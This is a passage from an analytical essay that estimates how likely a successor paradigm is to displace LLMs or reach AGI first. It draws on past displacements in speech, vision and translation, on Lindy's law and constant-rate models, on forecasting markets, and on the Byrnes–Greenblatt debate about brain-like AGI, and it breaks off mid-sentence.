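The comparison's biggest omission is computing power. Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, so the data alone didn't put deep networks ahead. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes AlexNet as nearly identical in design to a network from 1989, but with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Graphics processors made it possible to train a network that large, though the added computing power would not have been enough without the data.

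A shortage of data or computing power could explain most of the long incubations in the table. Statistical language research needed text that universities didn't have, and deep networks needed both labelled images and faster chips. The transformer doesn't fit the pattern of old algorithms and new data, because its inventors tested it in 2017 on translation data from 2014. Tabular data doesn't fit it either, because banks and hospitals have had tables for decades. TabPFN learned from artificial tables, so the field seems to have lacked the idea of training on them and the computing power to do it.

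Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) argues that each big step towards today's LLMs opened up a new source of data: labelled images, then the text of the web, then human ratings of answers, and finally automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The essay suggests that LSTMs or state-space models might have learned from the web instead if nobody had invented the transformer. Its evidence is a state-space model that, after about a year of adjustments, roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data.

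Two methods can learn equally well from the same data but need very different amounts of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs needed many times as much computation as transformers to reach the same loss, and that the gap grew with scale. Training an LSTM on the whole web might have been possible in principle but impractical because of the computation required.

### Shared tests

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let AI researchers settle disputes that theory couldn't. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and used keywords to track five approaches across 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

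In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed funding whichever speech-recognition team transcribed a set of new recordings most accurately, provided that all the teams shared their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model from the research company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model won decisively.

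The lack of a common test may well be why speech recognition, the slowest takeover in the table, took so long to change after IBM's first success. IBM's results of 1975–77 came from its own tests, which rivals could ignore. If the decisive result was instead the public contest of 1988, incubation took 13 years and the takeover at most two. Two years is probably too short, since hidden Markov models had been spreading throughout the 1980s.

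Computational linguistics also suggests that public contests speed up replacement. In 1988 the field had no single contest that everyone accepted, and the replacement took seven years. Image recognition and neural translation had yearly public contests, and each replacement took about one year. Contests speed up the change by producing scores that are hard to dispute. They also give researchers a reason to copy the winner, since improving the best existing system is the safest way to set the next record.

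Some of this pattern comes from how takeovers are measured. Where a contest exists, the dates come from its entries, which change sooner than papers do. Koch and Peterson's paper counts provide a partial check. They found that the number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, a year after AlexNet, while the number on other approaches stayed flat. Because the whole literature was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share fell. The rise doesn't show that deep learning had a majority of papers, but it does confirm that the change went beyond one contest.

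Benchmarks don't explain the delay before a new method catches on. Convolutional networks did well on shared tests of digit recognition in the 1990s, yet the field still turned towards support vector machines.

Benchmarks may now even lengthen incubation. Koch and Peterson call today's field a "monoculture", in which a new method that starts out behind has trouble getting attention. Machine-learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could stand out by learning from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced those plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep networks are so opaque that researchers find it hard to judge them by anything except their scores. If this is right, a promising new method could go unnoticed for longer and then take over within a year of its first clear win.

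### What the new method could reuse

Translation also shows how much the cost of switching fell from one change to the next.

| | Rules to statistics | Statistics to neural | Recurrent to transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | New | Reused | Reused |
| Tests and scoring | Mostly new | Reused | Reused |
| Software | New | New | Mostly reused |
| First publication to majority | 19 years | 4 years | 1 year |

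Teams that built rule-based translators had dictionaries, grammars and linguists. Statistical systems could use little of this and instead needed large collections of translated text and people who understood probability. Neural systems then learned from the same translated text, and researchers could score them with the tests already used for statistical systems.

Switching to transformers was easier still, because a team could replace the network and keep nearly everything else. For the 2018 translation contest, Bojar and colleagues provided several of the same training collections as the year before. The US Air Force Research Laboratory used one software package, Marian, for both the recurrent networks and the transformers in its combined system. Alibaba's transformers kept most of the techniques that had worked in earlier contests, such as splitting words into pieces.

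Poor software support slows replacement. MiniMax gave it as one reason for returning to full attention after trying a hybrid.

Ease of switching can't make a method good, though. Neural networks for tabular data could always use the same tables and accuracy measures as boosted trees, yet they performed worse for more than a decade after AlexNet. Reuse therefore helps explain the short takeovers but does little to explain the long incubations.

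### Fit with existing hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks do huge numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors handle inefficiently, and they took off only after researchers began using graphics chips made for video games. In one of Hooker's examples, Google used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats in 2012, and a paper published a year later solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. This account fits the long delay before deep networks took off and the short one before transformers did, since transformers suited the chips already in use. It fits other cases badly. Statistical speech recognition beat rule-based methods on general-purpose computers, and neural networks had still not replaced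 boosted trees long after graphics chips became standard. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, though *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design too.

### Converts and newcomers

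The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 small research areas in which those scientists had recently worked. Their controls were 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. They compared the change in the number of papers in each area after the scientist's death with the change in its control areas over the same years, excluding the dead scientist's own papers.

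Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The rise was about 38 percent for papers that ended up among the most-cited 1 percent. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the area before, though they weren't necessarily young.

Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure than that the stars kept them away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on panels that reviewed government grants, and another three edited journals.

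These effects are too small and too slow to explain what happened in AI. The newcomers needed about five years to make up for the collaborators' decline, but most entrants in the ImageNet contest were using deep networks after one year. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying their results to other fields. They studied ordinary progress within a paradigm, and they note that earlier research on paradigm shifts found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept new ideas.

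Newcomers from speech research played a large part in the change of paradigm in computational linguistics. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) sorted about 13,000 papers into topics and tracked how their authors moved between topics. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first published in 1989, when US government contests were drawing people in, 25 were speech researchers. After the contests ended, 16 of the 25 never published at the field's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving from speech to written language.

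Anderson and colleagues found that existing authors also moved into probabilistic topics through the contests during the 1990s. They don't say what share of the new statistical work came from these converts, so it is hard to tell whether converts or newcomers mattered more.

Later changes also involved both newcomers and established groups. Most of the teams in the 2013 ImageNet contest were new, but established groups switched too, such as Oxford and Amsterdam in image recognition and Edinburgh and Systran in translation. When a field changes in a year or two, many of the people in it must be the same as before.

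### How much three cases can show

The dates broadly fit a pattern of long but variable incubation followed by a short takeover. Incubation lasted anywhere from almost no time to 23 years. The takeovers with known end dates took one or two years, except for the first change in speech recognition and computational linguistics.

The evidence that takeovers are getting shorter is weaker. Most of the drop in duration came between the first change and the second, and annual contests can't measure a takeover of less than a year. The measure also changed along the way. By share of papers, the takeover barely shortened. Statistical methods in computational linguistics took about seven years to pass half, and transformers still hadn't done so five years after their decisive result.

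Even the sequence in translation, from 19 years to 4 to 1, is weak evidence that replacements are getting faster. Three different numbers can come in six orders, so chance alone would produce a steady decline one time in six. The sequence also depends on the chosen start dates. Sennrich's timeline includes an early neural translator from 1987, with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. Counting neural translation from that system, and the transformer from the 2014 attention paper, gives 19, 30 and 4 years. Adding speech and images doesn't triple the evidence, because the same methods, and often the same laboratories, produced the changes in several fields.

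If takeovers did get shorter, researchers may have become quicker at switching, or the changes may have become smaller. If smaller changes are the reason, a successor that differs from LLMs as much as statistical methods differed from rule-based ones could again take many years to spread, though this time shared tests would exist from the start.

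## What probabilities does the record give?

The record gives a 19 to 33 percent chance of another displacement within five years, depending on when the count starts. A rule based only on the transformer's age gives 36 percent. It is harder to estimate the chance that a successor reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability at most intellectual work, before LLMs do. One plausible set of inputs, which assumes LLMs are five years away from AGI, gives about 18 percent. The estimate falls to 3 percent if they are two years away and rises to 58 percent if they are twenty years away.

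### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Lindy's law in May 2026 to estimate how soon a new paradigm might arrive. According to this rule of thumb, something that has lasted a years will probably last about another a years. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about the careers of comedians. In its exact form it is

P(no successor for t more years) = a / (a + t)

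Under this formula, the median wait for a successor equals the paradigm's current age, a, and there is a 25 percent chance that one arrives within a/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five.

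He applied the rule only to those two cases. The other rows of the table are illustrations that use two more dates from his list and the 2012 ImageNet result.

| Last change of this size | Year | 25 percent point | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in LLMs | 2024 | 0.7 years | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, from ImageNet | 2012 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 26% |
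| Deep learning, Alexander's date | 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 19.7 years | 59 years | 8% |

People who think LLMs will become AGI often expect it in three to five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires a new paradigm should give AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving about as soon.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander illustrates prediction from age alone with a geyser whose sign gives the time of its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86 percent chance (60/70) of another within the next hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. He recommends the rule only as a default for people who know nothing else about the process.

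Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the formula in a way that doesn't depend on walking past at a random moment. Suppose the transformer faces the same risk k of replacement every year, but nobody knows k, and all values from 0 to some maximum K are equally likely. For a given k, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−kT). Averaging over k gives

S(T) = (1 − e^(−KT)) / (KT) ≈ 1 / (KT)

when KT is large. The chance of lasting t more years after surviving for a years is S(a + t) / S(a), which is a/(a + t). The transformer doesn't become any harder to replace as it ages. Each year it survives is just further evidence that k was low all along.

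The 25 percent point depends heavily on this choice of prior. A more general version of the formula is (a/(a + t)) to the power α, and Alexander's figures assume that α is 1. Ord shows that α must be 2 for the average remaining life to equal the age, as Mandelbrot said it does. For the transformer, that gives a median of 3.7 years and a 25 percent point of 1.4 years. Another mechanism, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it hits zero, makes α 1/2 and gives 27 and 7 years. When α is 1, the median wait is nine years but the average is infinite, because the formula gives so much weight to very long survival.

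### Alexander's case for a faster change

Alexander regards the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. The easiest discoveries might already be gone, but fields also gain researchers over time. He thinks these two effects usually cancel out, so advances come at a roughly constant pace. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves.

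He also expects only a short delay after a new method is invented, because the computing power to scale it up already exists. The leading laboratories have no reason to risk pursuing a new method while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, he would expect a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried out proposals they already have, and then progress would resume where LLMs left off.

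If a new method needs five years to mature, as the transformer did before ChatGPT, the points at which Alexander's probabilities reach 25 percent move from three and five years to eight and ten. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten doubted the claim that those five years were mostly spent on scaling. One pointed out that AI research requires many experiments, often one after another, and guessed that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computers.

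### Objections to the Lindy estimate

The bluntest objection in the comments was that Alexander was doing statistics with a single data point. Another was that the estimate depends on when it is made. In 2018, a year after the transformer appeared, the rule would have given an 89 percent chance of a successor by 2026. In 2009, counting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, it would have given deep learning a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2010, the year Alexander gives for its arrival.

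The estimated wait also grows the longer no successor appears. If there is none by 2033, the median wait will have grown from nine years to 16, so a replacement never becomes due. This isn't a mistake, though it bothered several commenters. One defender compared it to playing a video game for a rare reward without knowing the odds. The longer the player goes without the reward, the rarer it probably is. Ord shows that if someone makes a Lindy estimate in every year of a thing's life, half the estimates will be too high and half too low. He adds that individual estimates can still be very wrong.

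A deeper criticism concerns the random moment in the geyser story. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning in 1993 to predict how long Broadway plays, governments and the human species would last. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that half of all things in progress at a random moment are in the first half of their lives, but this applies to things whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on what the forecaster already believed about lifespans (the prior), and only one prior leads to Gott's formula. Caves thinks the formula is the best bet only when a process has no identifiable time scale.

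Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and picked the six that were over ten. Under Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before doubling their ages.

AI research has time scales, though it is less predictable than a dog's life. The decisive result of the second displacement came 24 years after that of the first, and the third followed 5 years later. One commenter argued that since deep learning took over 40 years to follow the multi-layer perceptron, another advance of that size should take about as long, not 16 years. Alexander replied that he wanted the average time between breakthroughs, and would give recent ones more weight because conditions may have changed. His approach is closer to a constant-rate estimate than to Lindy's law.

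Other commenters worried that nearly all the money goes to LLMs, and that a founder who promised to match the LLMs of ten years ago within a decade would struggle to raise billions. Alexander replied that investors often fund strange ideas. Another commenter named four start-ups, founded by Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver, that had each raised over a billion dollars. It isn't clear that all four are avoiding LLMs.

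### A constant-rate estimate

Suppose displacements happen at random but at a steady average rate of r per year. The chance of at least one in the next t years is then

1 − e^(−rt)

The three decisive results date from 1988 (computational linguistics), 2012 (image recognition) and 2017 (translation). From 1988 to 2026, the rate r is 3/38, or 0.079 per year, which implies a 33 percent chance of another such result within five years. If the period starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, r is 3/70, or 0.043 per year, and the chance is 19 percent.

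The first figure is too high because the count starts in 1988, the date of the first displacement, and so is certain to include at least one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that a guaranteed event gives no information about the rate and should be left out. Without the 1988 displacement, there are two in 38 years, which gives a rate of 0.053 per year and a 23 percent chance of another within five years.

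Two or three events can't determine a rate precisely, so Sevilla and Erdil also treat r as uncertain. They start from a prior that doesn't depend on whether one measures time in days or years. They then add one imaginary event, so that the formula still works when nothing has happened yet. With S real events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

If the count starts at the first event, S should exclude that event. The table applies this to the AI record. Its last column shows the range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true five-year probability.

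| Count starts | Displacements counted | Simple estimate | With the prior | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 3 | 19% | 24% | 9–43% |
| 1988, including the first | 3 | 33% | 39% | 16–64% |
| 1988, excluding the first | 2 | 23% | 31% | 10–56% |

The last row's range comes from the 5th and 95th percentiles of a gamma distribution with shape 3, which are 0.82 and 6.30. Dividing them by 38 gives rates of 0.022 and 0.166, and the formula 1 − e^(−5r) converts these rates to probabilities of 10 and 56 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary event raises estimates, especially when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

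Lindy's law is a special case of their formula. If the count starts in 2017 and excludes the transformer itself, T is 9, S is 0, and the formula becomes 9/(9 + t). So Alexander's estimate is a constant-rate estimate that excludes everything before the most recent displacement. It gives a 36 percent chance of another displacement within five years, compared with 31 percent when the earlier displacements are included.

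What counts as a displacement matters at least as much as the starting date. With the simple formula and a 1956 start, the five-year chance is 25 percent if hybrids such as Kimi K3 are a fourth displacement, 13 percent if the transformer was only an improvement within deep learning, and 7 percent if nothing since the switch from rules to learning was deep enough to count. The failed predictions described earlier don't lower these figures, because r is the number of displacements, whether or not anyone predicted them.

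### A race to AGI

A successor could displace LLMs and still come too late to be the first AGI. Suppose a successor arrives at rate r and then needs L years to mature into AGI, while LLMs reach AGI at rate h. For the successor to be first, it has to arrive before LLMs reach AGI, and the chance of that is its share of the combined rate, r/(r + h). LLMs must then go another L years without reaching AGI, which has a probability of e^(−hL). Multiplying the two gives

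P(successor first) = r/(r + h) · e^(−hL)

This example uses the higher rate of 0.079 and a lag of five years, the time from the transformer to ChatGPT. If LLMs have an even chance of reaching AGI within five years, h is ln 2 / 5, or 0.139. The successor's chance of being first is then 0.36 × 0.50, or about 18 percent.

A brain-like successor is less likely, since most new approaches don't copy the brain's learning algorithms. If one successor in five does, r falls to 0.016 and the chance falls to about 5 percent. That estimate considers only the brain-like approach and LLMs. If other successors could also get there first, the chance is a fifth of 18 percent, or about 4 percent. The one-in-five share is a guess, because three displacements are too few to estimate it.

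The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Any successor first | Brain-like successor first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 5% |
| LLM median of 2 years | 3% | 1% |
| LLM median of 10 years | 38% | 13% |
| LLM median of 20 years | 58% | 26% |
| No lag | 36% | 10% |
| Lag of 2 years | 28% | 8% |
| Lag of 10 years | 9% | 3% |
| r = 0.053 (from 1988, excluding the first) | 14% | 4% |
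| r = 0.043 (from 1956) | 12% | 3% |

The date for LLMs affects the result most, and the historical record contains no information about it. If Alexander is right that a successor would need almost no time to mature, its chance doubles. Changing the start of the count moves the result by only a few percentage points, although it had a large effect on the five-year estimate. Replacing the constant rate with Lindy's law and a transformer age of nine also gives 18 percent.

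Published forecasts differ on when AGI will arrive. Forecasters on Metaculus have predicted that the first "weakly general" AI system, a lower bar than AGI, will arrive in September 2027. If LLMs had an even chance of reaching full AGI by then, a successor that needed five years to mature would have less than one chance in a thousand of reaching AGI first. The Information reported later forecasts, with Manifold traders giving AGI an even chance of arriving before 2036 and Sutskever expecting an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

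Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. AI company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. But fast progress so far doesn't guarantee that LLMs will reach AGI, and Ord argues in *Writing* for a very broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive.

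A broader distribution changes the answer even if its middle stays the same. If medians of 2, 5 and 20 years are equally plausible, the successor's chance averages 27 percent, compared with 18 percent for a five-year median alone, because including the 20-year median raises the average more than including the 2-year median lowers it.

### Independence

The race formula assumes that the two arrival times are independent, which is almost certainly false. If LLMs stall, money and researchers will move to alternatives, so r would rise as h falls. The dependence probably matters less than it seems. For example, if LLM medians of 2.5 and 20 years get equal weight and r is 0.08 in both cases, the successor is first 32 percent of the time. Lowering r to 0.04 in the fast case and raising it to 0.12 in the slow one changes that to 34 percent.

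LLMs could have a much larger effect if they become good enough at AI research to speed up the search for their own replacement. Both r and h could then rise, and the lag could shrink. If LLMs tripled r and cut the lag to one year, and still had an even chance of reaching AGI within five years, the successor would be first 55 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that LLMs will eventually produce AGI, which many researchers doubt. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up LLMs was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to Fortune (2025), the survey question was about scaling up "current approaches", which leaves open whether LLMs could succeed with some further invention. The survey was published in March 2025, before much of the progress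 that Todd scored. But Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and LeCun still disagreed at Davos in January 2026 about how close current models were to human intelligence.

Suppose there is a chance c that LLMs can never reach AGI, and that a successor eventually can. The successor's chance of being first then becomes c + (1 − c) × 0.18, which is 34 percent when c is 20 percent and 59 percent when c is 50 percent.

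Someone who rules out LLMs as a route to AGI only has to estimate how long a successor will take. With r between 0.053 and 0.079 and a five-year lag, the median wait is 14 to 18 years. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AGI who doubts that LLMs will scale to superintelligence, gave a similar estimate in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He expects superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, but allowed that it could come sooner or later. If only one successor in five is brain-like, however, the same method gives a median wait of about 49 years for a brain-like one, so Byrnes's range requires a faster rate than the historical one.

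### Forecasts of the first AGI's architecture

Forecasters have also bet directly on whether the first AGI will be a transformer. The probability on Manifold was 51 percent at one point and 44 percent later. The implied chance of something else is therefore about half, far above the 18 percent from the race formula.

The market's definition of a transformer explains some of the gap. If it is unclear whether attention does most of the mixing between tokens, the developers' description of their model decides. An LLM with mostly recurrent layers could therefore count as a non-transformer in the market, even though it would be a win for LLMs in the race.

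Longer timelines could explain the rest. With r at 0.079 and a five-year lag, the race formula gives 50 percent when the LLM median is 15 years. The median for AGI of either kind is then about nine years, since either paradigm could reach it first. That is close to the 50 percent chance of AGI by around 2036 that The Information reported from Manifold, so the two market prices are fairly consistent. The match may be a coincidence, because the prices come from different markets and dates.

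A smaller market, Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, separates several outcomes that a yes-or-no question lumps together:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Transformers are enough | 7% |
| Breakthroughs are needed, but they build on transformers | 50% |
| Another kind of large foundation model is needed | 5% |
| A paradigm shift is needed | 38% |

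Most of the probability goes to neither side of the usual argument, but only nine people had traded on the question, so one confident trader could move the probabilities a long way. Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, at 31 percent, is just as thinly traded. Hassabis's view is roughly that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs but that large foundation models will be a key part of it. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, has said that transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology the field will need.

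Forecasters are much surer about deep learning as a whole. On Metaculus, 267 people forecast Barnett's question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and the community median reached 95 percent. The mean was 85 percent, so a minority had serious doubts. Together with the transformer market, this suggests that forecasters who expect a successor to the transformer mostly expect another deep network, which would be a smaller change than the one from rules to statistics.

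Short-term forecasting questions give a rough check on r. In early 2025, 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* gave an 87 percent chance that transformer-derived models would still lead language modelling that December, which they did. The implied 13 percent chance of a change within a year is higher than the 8 percent that r = 0.079 gives, but one correct forecast is little evidence for either number. Traders on Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* have put the chance of such an advance by the end of 2026 at 27 percent. That question requires less than displacement, because a much better model that combined a transformer with other components would count even if nobody else adopted the design.

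## Does the record apply to brain-like AGI against language models?

Past displacements are a fair guide to how quickly researchers would switch to a brain-like method once it clearly worked, but a poor guide to when someone will find such a method or how much better than LLMs it would be. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AGI, expects a much larger improvement than any in the record.

### Byrnes's forecast

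In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes says he believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In his view, human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. It runs mainly in the cortex, which is made of about 100 million copies of roughly the same small circuit. The design of the whole brain fits in a rather small genome, and people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes takes this as proof that an algorithm better than today's exists.

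| Question | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| When will superintelligence arrive? | Probably in 5 to 25 years |
| How long will the new method take to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent? | 0 to 2 years |
| How much research will that stretch need? | Perhaps 0 to 30 person-years |
| How much hardware will it take to train a human-level system? | About one gaming graphics card |

For the early end of his range, he points out that LLMs didn't exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023. A new paradigm could move faster, because the data centres and trained experts are already there. For the late end, he thinks we can't rule out the search lasting until 2050, because that isn't far away. He also says nobody really knows.

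Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 2 years depends on how the two kinds of system learn. An LLM imitates human text, which quickly gives it many human abilities but, he argues, little beyond them. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. He expects it to be worse than LLMs for a long time, but by the time it could do something impressive that they couldn't, it would have nearly everything it needed to overtake people as well.

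The interval is short partly because of how he defines "relevant". He starts counting only when the new system does things that LLMs can't. LLMs have improved a great deal since June 2025, so a brain-like system now has to be more capable before it counts as relevant, and it then has less left to improve before it reaches superintelligence. Counting from the system's first sensible conversation would give a longer interval for the same events.

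### The seven-year argument

In October 2025, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Byrnes challenged a writer who had called AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely. The writer expected something to replace LLMs eventually, but thought that even if someone discovered it soon, it was extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI within seven years.

Byrnes answered with the example of LLMs, whose progress would have sounded absurd if someone had predicted it in 2018. There were only one or two papers on them then, and the best AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later there were about 40,000 papers, and LLMs could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

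The writer didn't find this persuasive. People who expect LLMs to become AGI mostly think it will take another two to seven years on top of the seven so far, for a total of 9 to 14. If LLMs don't lead to AGI, as Byrnes believes, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI. The writer offered some longer comparisons, including Yann LeCun's and Rich Sutton's research plans.

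| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First LLMs, 2018 | GPT-4, 2023 | 5 |
| First LLMs, 2018 | LLMs of 2025 | 7 |
| Core of backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, which the writer dated to 2011 | 41 |
| First model of a neural network, 1943 | AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 |
| LeCun's 2022 paper on his route to AGI | Human-level AI, by LeCun's 2024 estimate | At least 12 |
| Sutton's 2022 research plan | A 25 percent chance of understanding intelligence, by Sutton's estimate | 8 |

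Sutton's figure is hard to use because understanding intelligence may not mean being able to build it. Byrnes also noted that a 25 percent chance by 2030 hardly supports "extremely unlikely". The writer saw both researchers' dates as goals they would probably miss.

Much of this disagreement is over which paper to count from. Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes far more than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. He was disputing how long it takes from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. The first paper on the method that replaces LLMs might already be ten years old. Most of the writer's 41 years therefore come before the period Byrnes was talking about.

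Nobody can tell when Byrnes's clock has started. Researchers publish thousands of obscure papers a year, and only hindsight will show which one was the last before a breakthrough. The end of the interval is also uncertain, because none of the historical comparisons in the table ends in AGI. They give the time to AlexNet or GPT-4 and leave out the remaining time to AGI.

The writer put the chance of AGI within seven years, by any route, at well under 0.1 percent, but gave no separate number for a new paradigm. Byrnes said he wouldn't have bothered to object to "less than 20 percent". If a new method takes five years to mature, the constant-rate estimate gives an 8 to 15 percent chance that a successor arrives and matures within seven years. That is probably too high as a chance of AGI, because it assumes that any successor would be good enough to reach AGI. Even so, the estimate would have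 to be about a hundred times too high for the writer's figure to be right.

The writer also cited failed predictions about AI as a reason for doubt. Byrnes replied that the same reasoning would have counted against the Wright brothers in 1900.

### The case for gradual change

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that even a very different paradigm would probably arrive gradually. The first versions would be inefficient, so they would need huge computing clusters, which AI companies already have. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

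Developers would also have good reason to combine early brain-like systems with LLMs, or train them on human text, to make them useful sooner. A system modelled on the brain could learn by imitation on that scale even if the brain doesn't. On the idea that intelligence has a simple core, Greenblatt pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs still took many years of research.

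He also disputed the comparison with Go. Programs took years to pass through the range of human skill at Go, but AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt estimated that a tenfold increase in computation raised playing strength by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation.

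For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once systems match the best people. To get three standard deviations beyond the best person would take

10^(3/1.2) ≈ 316

times as much computation. If one gaming card is enough for human-level AI, a small company could afford 316 of them, and Byrnes's rapid leap remains possible. If the first human-level version fills a large data centre, nobody has 316 of those to spare, and progress has to wait for more chips or better algorithms.

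So the main disagreement may be over how much computation the first working version needs. Byrnes guesses about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of what GPT-4's training took. Another commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That is 15 times Byrnes's figure, but it cost only about $200,000 in 2025. Both figures assume a system about as efficient as the brain. Greenblatt thinks researchers could first build a working system that is a thousand times less efficient, and then take a long time to close the gap.

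Another commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm might combine, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found some of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and still have years of work ahead. Someone else replied that people copying a finished design won't necessarily find its parts in an order that makes each step useful. Steam engines developed gradually, but a piece-by-piece copy of a modern one may not run until the last piece is in place.

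The past displacements give each side some support. Neural translation overtook the older systems within a year, which resembles the sudden rise Byrnes expects. But the leads that AlexNet and the transformer had over their rivals were far smaller than a jump from worse than LLMs to superintelligence. Hybrids that combine linear and full attention also fit Greenblatt's prediction of a merger.

### Byrnes's answer

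Byrnes doubts that a merger would help. He thinks LLM researchers already use most of the brain's useful tricks but lack the cortex's learning algorithm. Adding imitation might even do harm, since someone who hears a confusing remark usually learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it.

He compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that the analogy better suits a slower scenario, in which LLMs first automate a large share of human work and their successor then overtakes the best people with a year or two of heavy computation.

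Byrnes also asked what the improvements to LLMs since 2019 had consisted of, and answered in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026. He thinks researchers who try a new method soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. Others think every method has a long tail of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and add up to a huge gain. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like method would also need little refinement.

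Estimates of progress in LLMs seem to support the long tail. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which would be a reduction of about 4,000 times between early 2018 and early 2026. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm account for a factor of less than 10. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5 for five smaller refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and 2 for everything they left out, which multiply to 9. He attributes much of the remaining difference to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scale, which looks like continuing algorithmic progress even if nobody improves the algorithm.

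As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a drop of roughly 600 times. His rough guess at the causes is:

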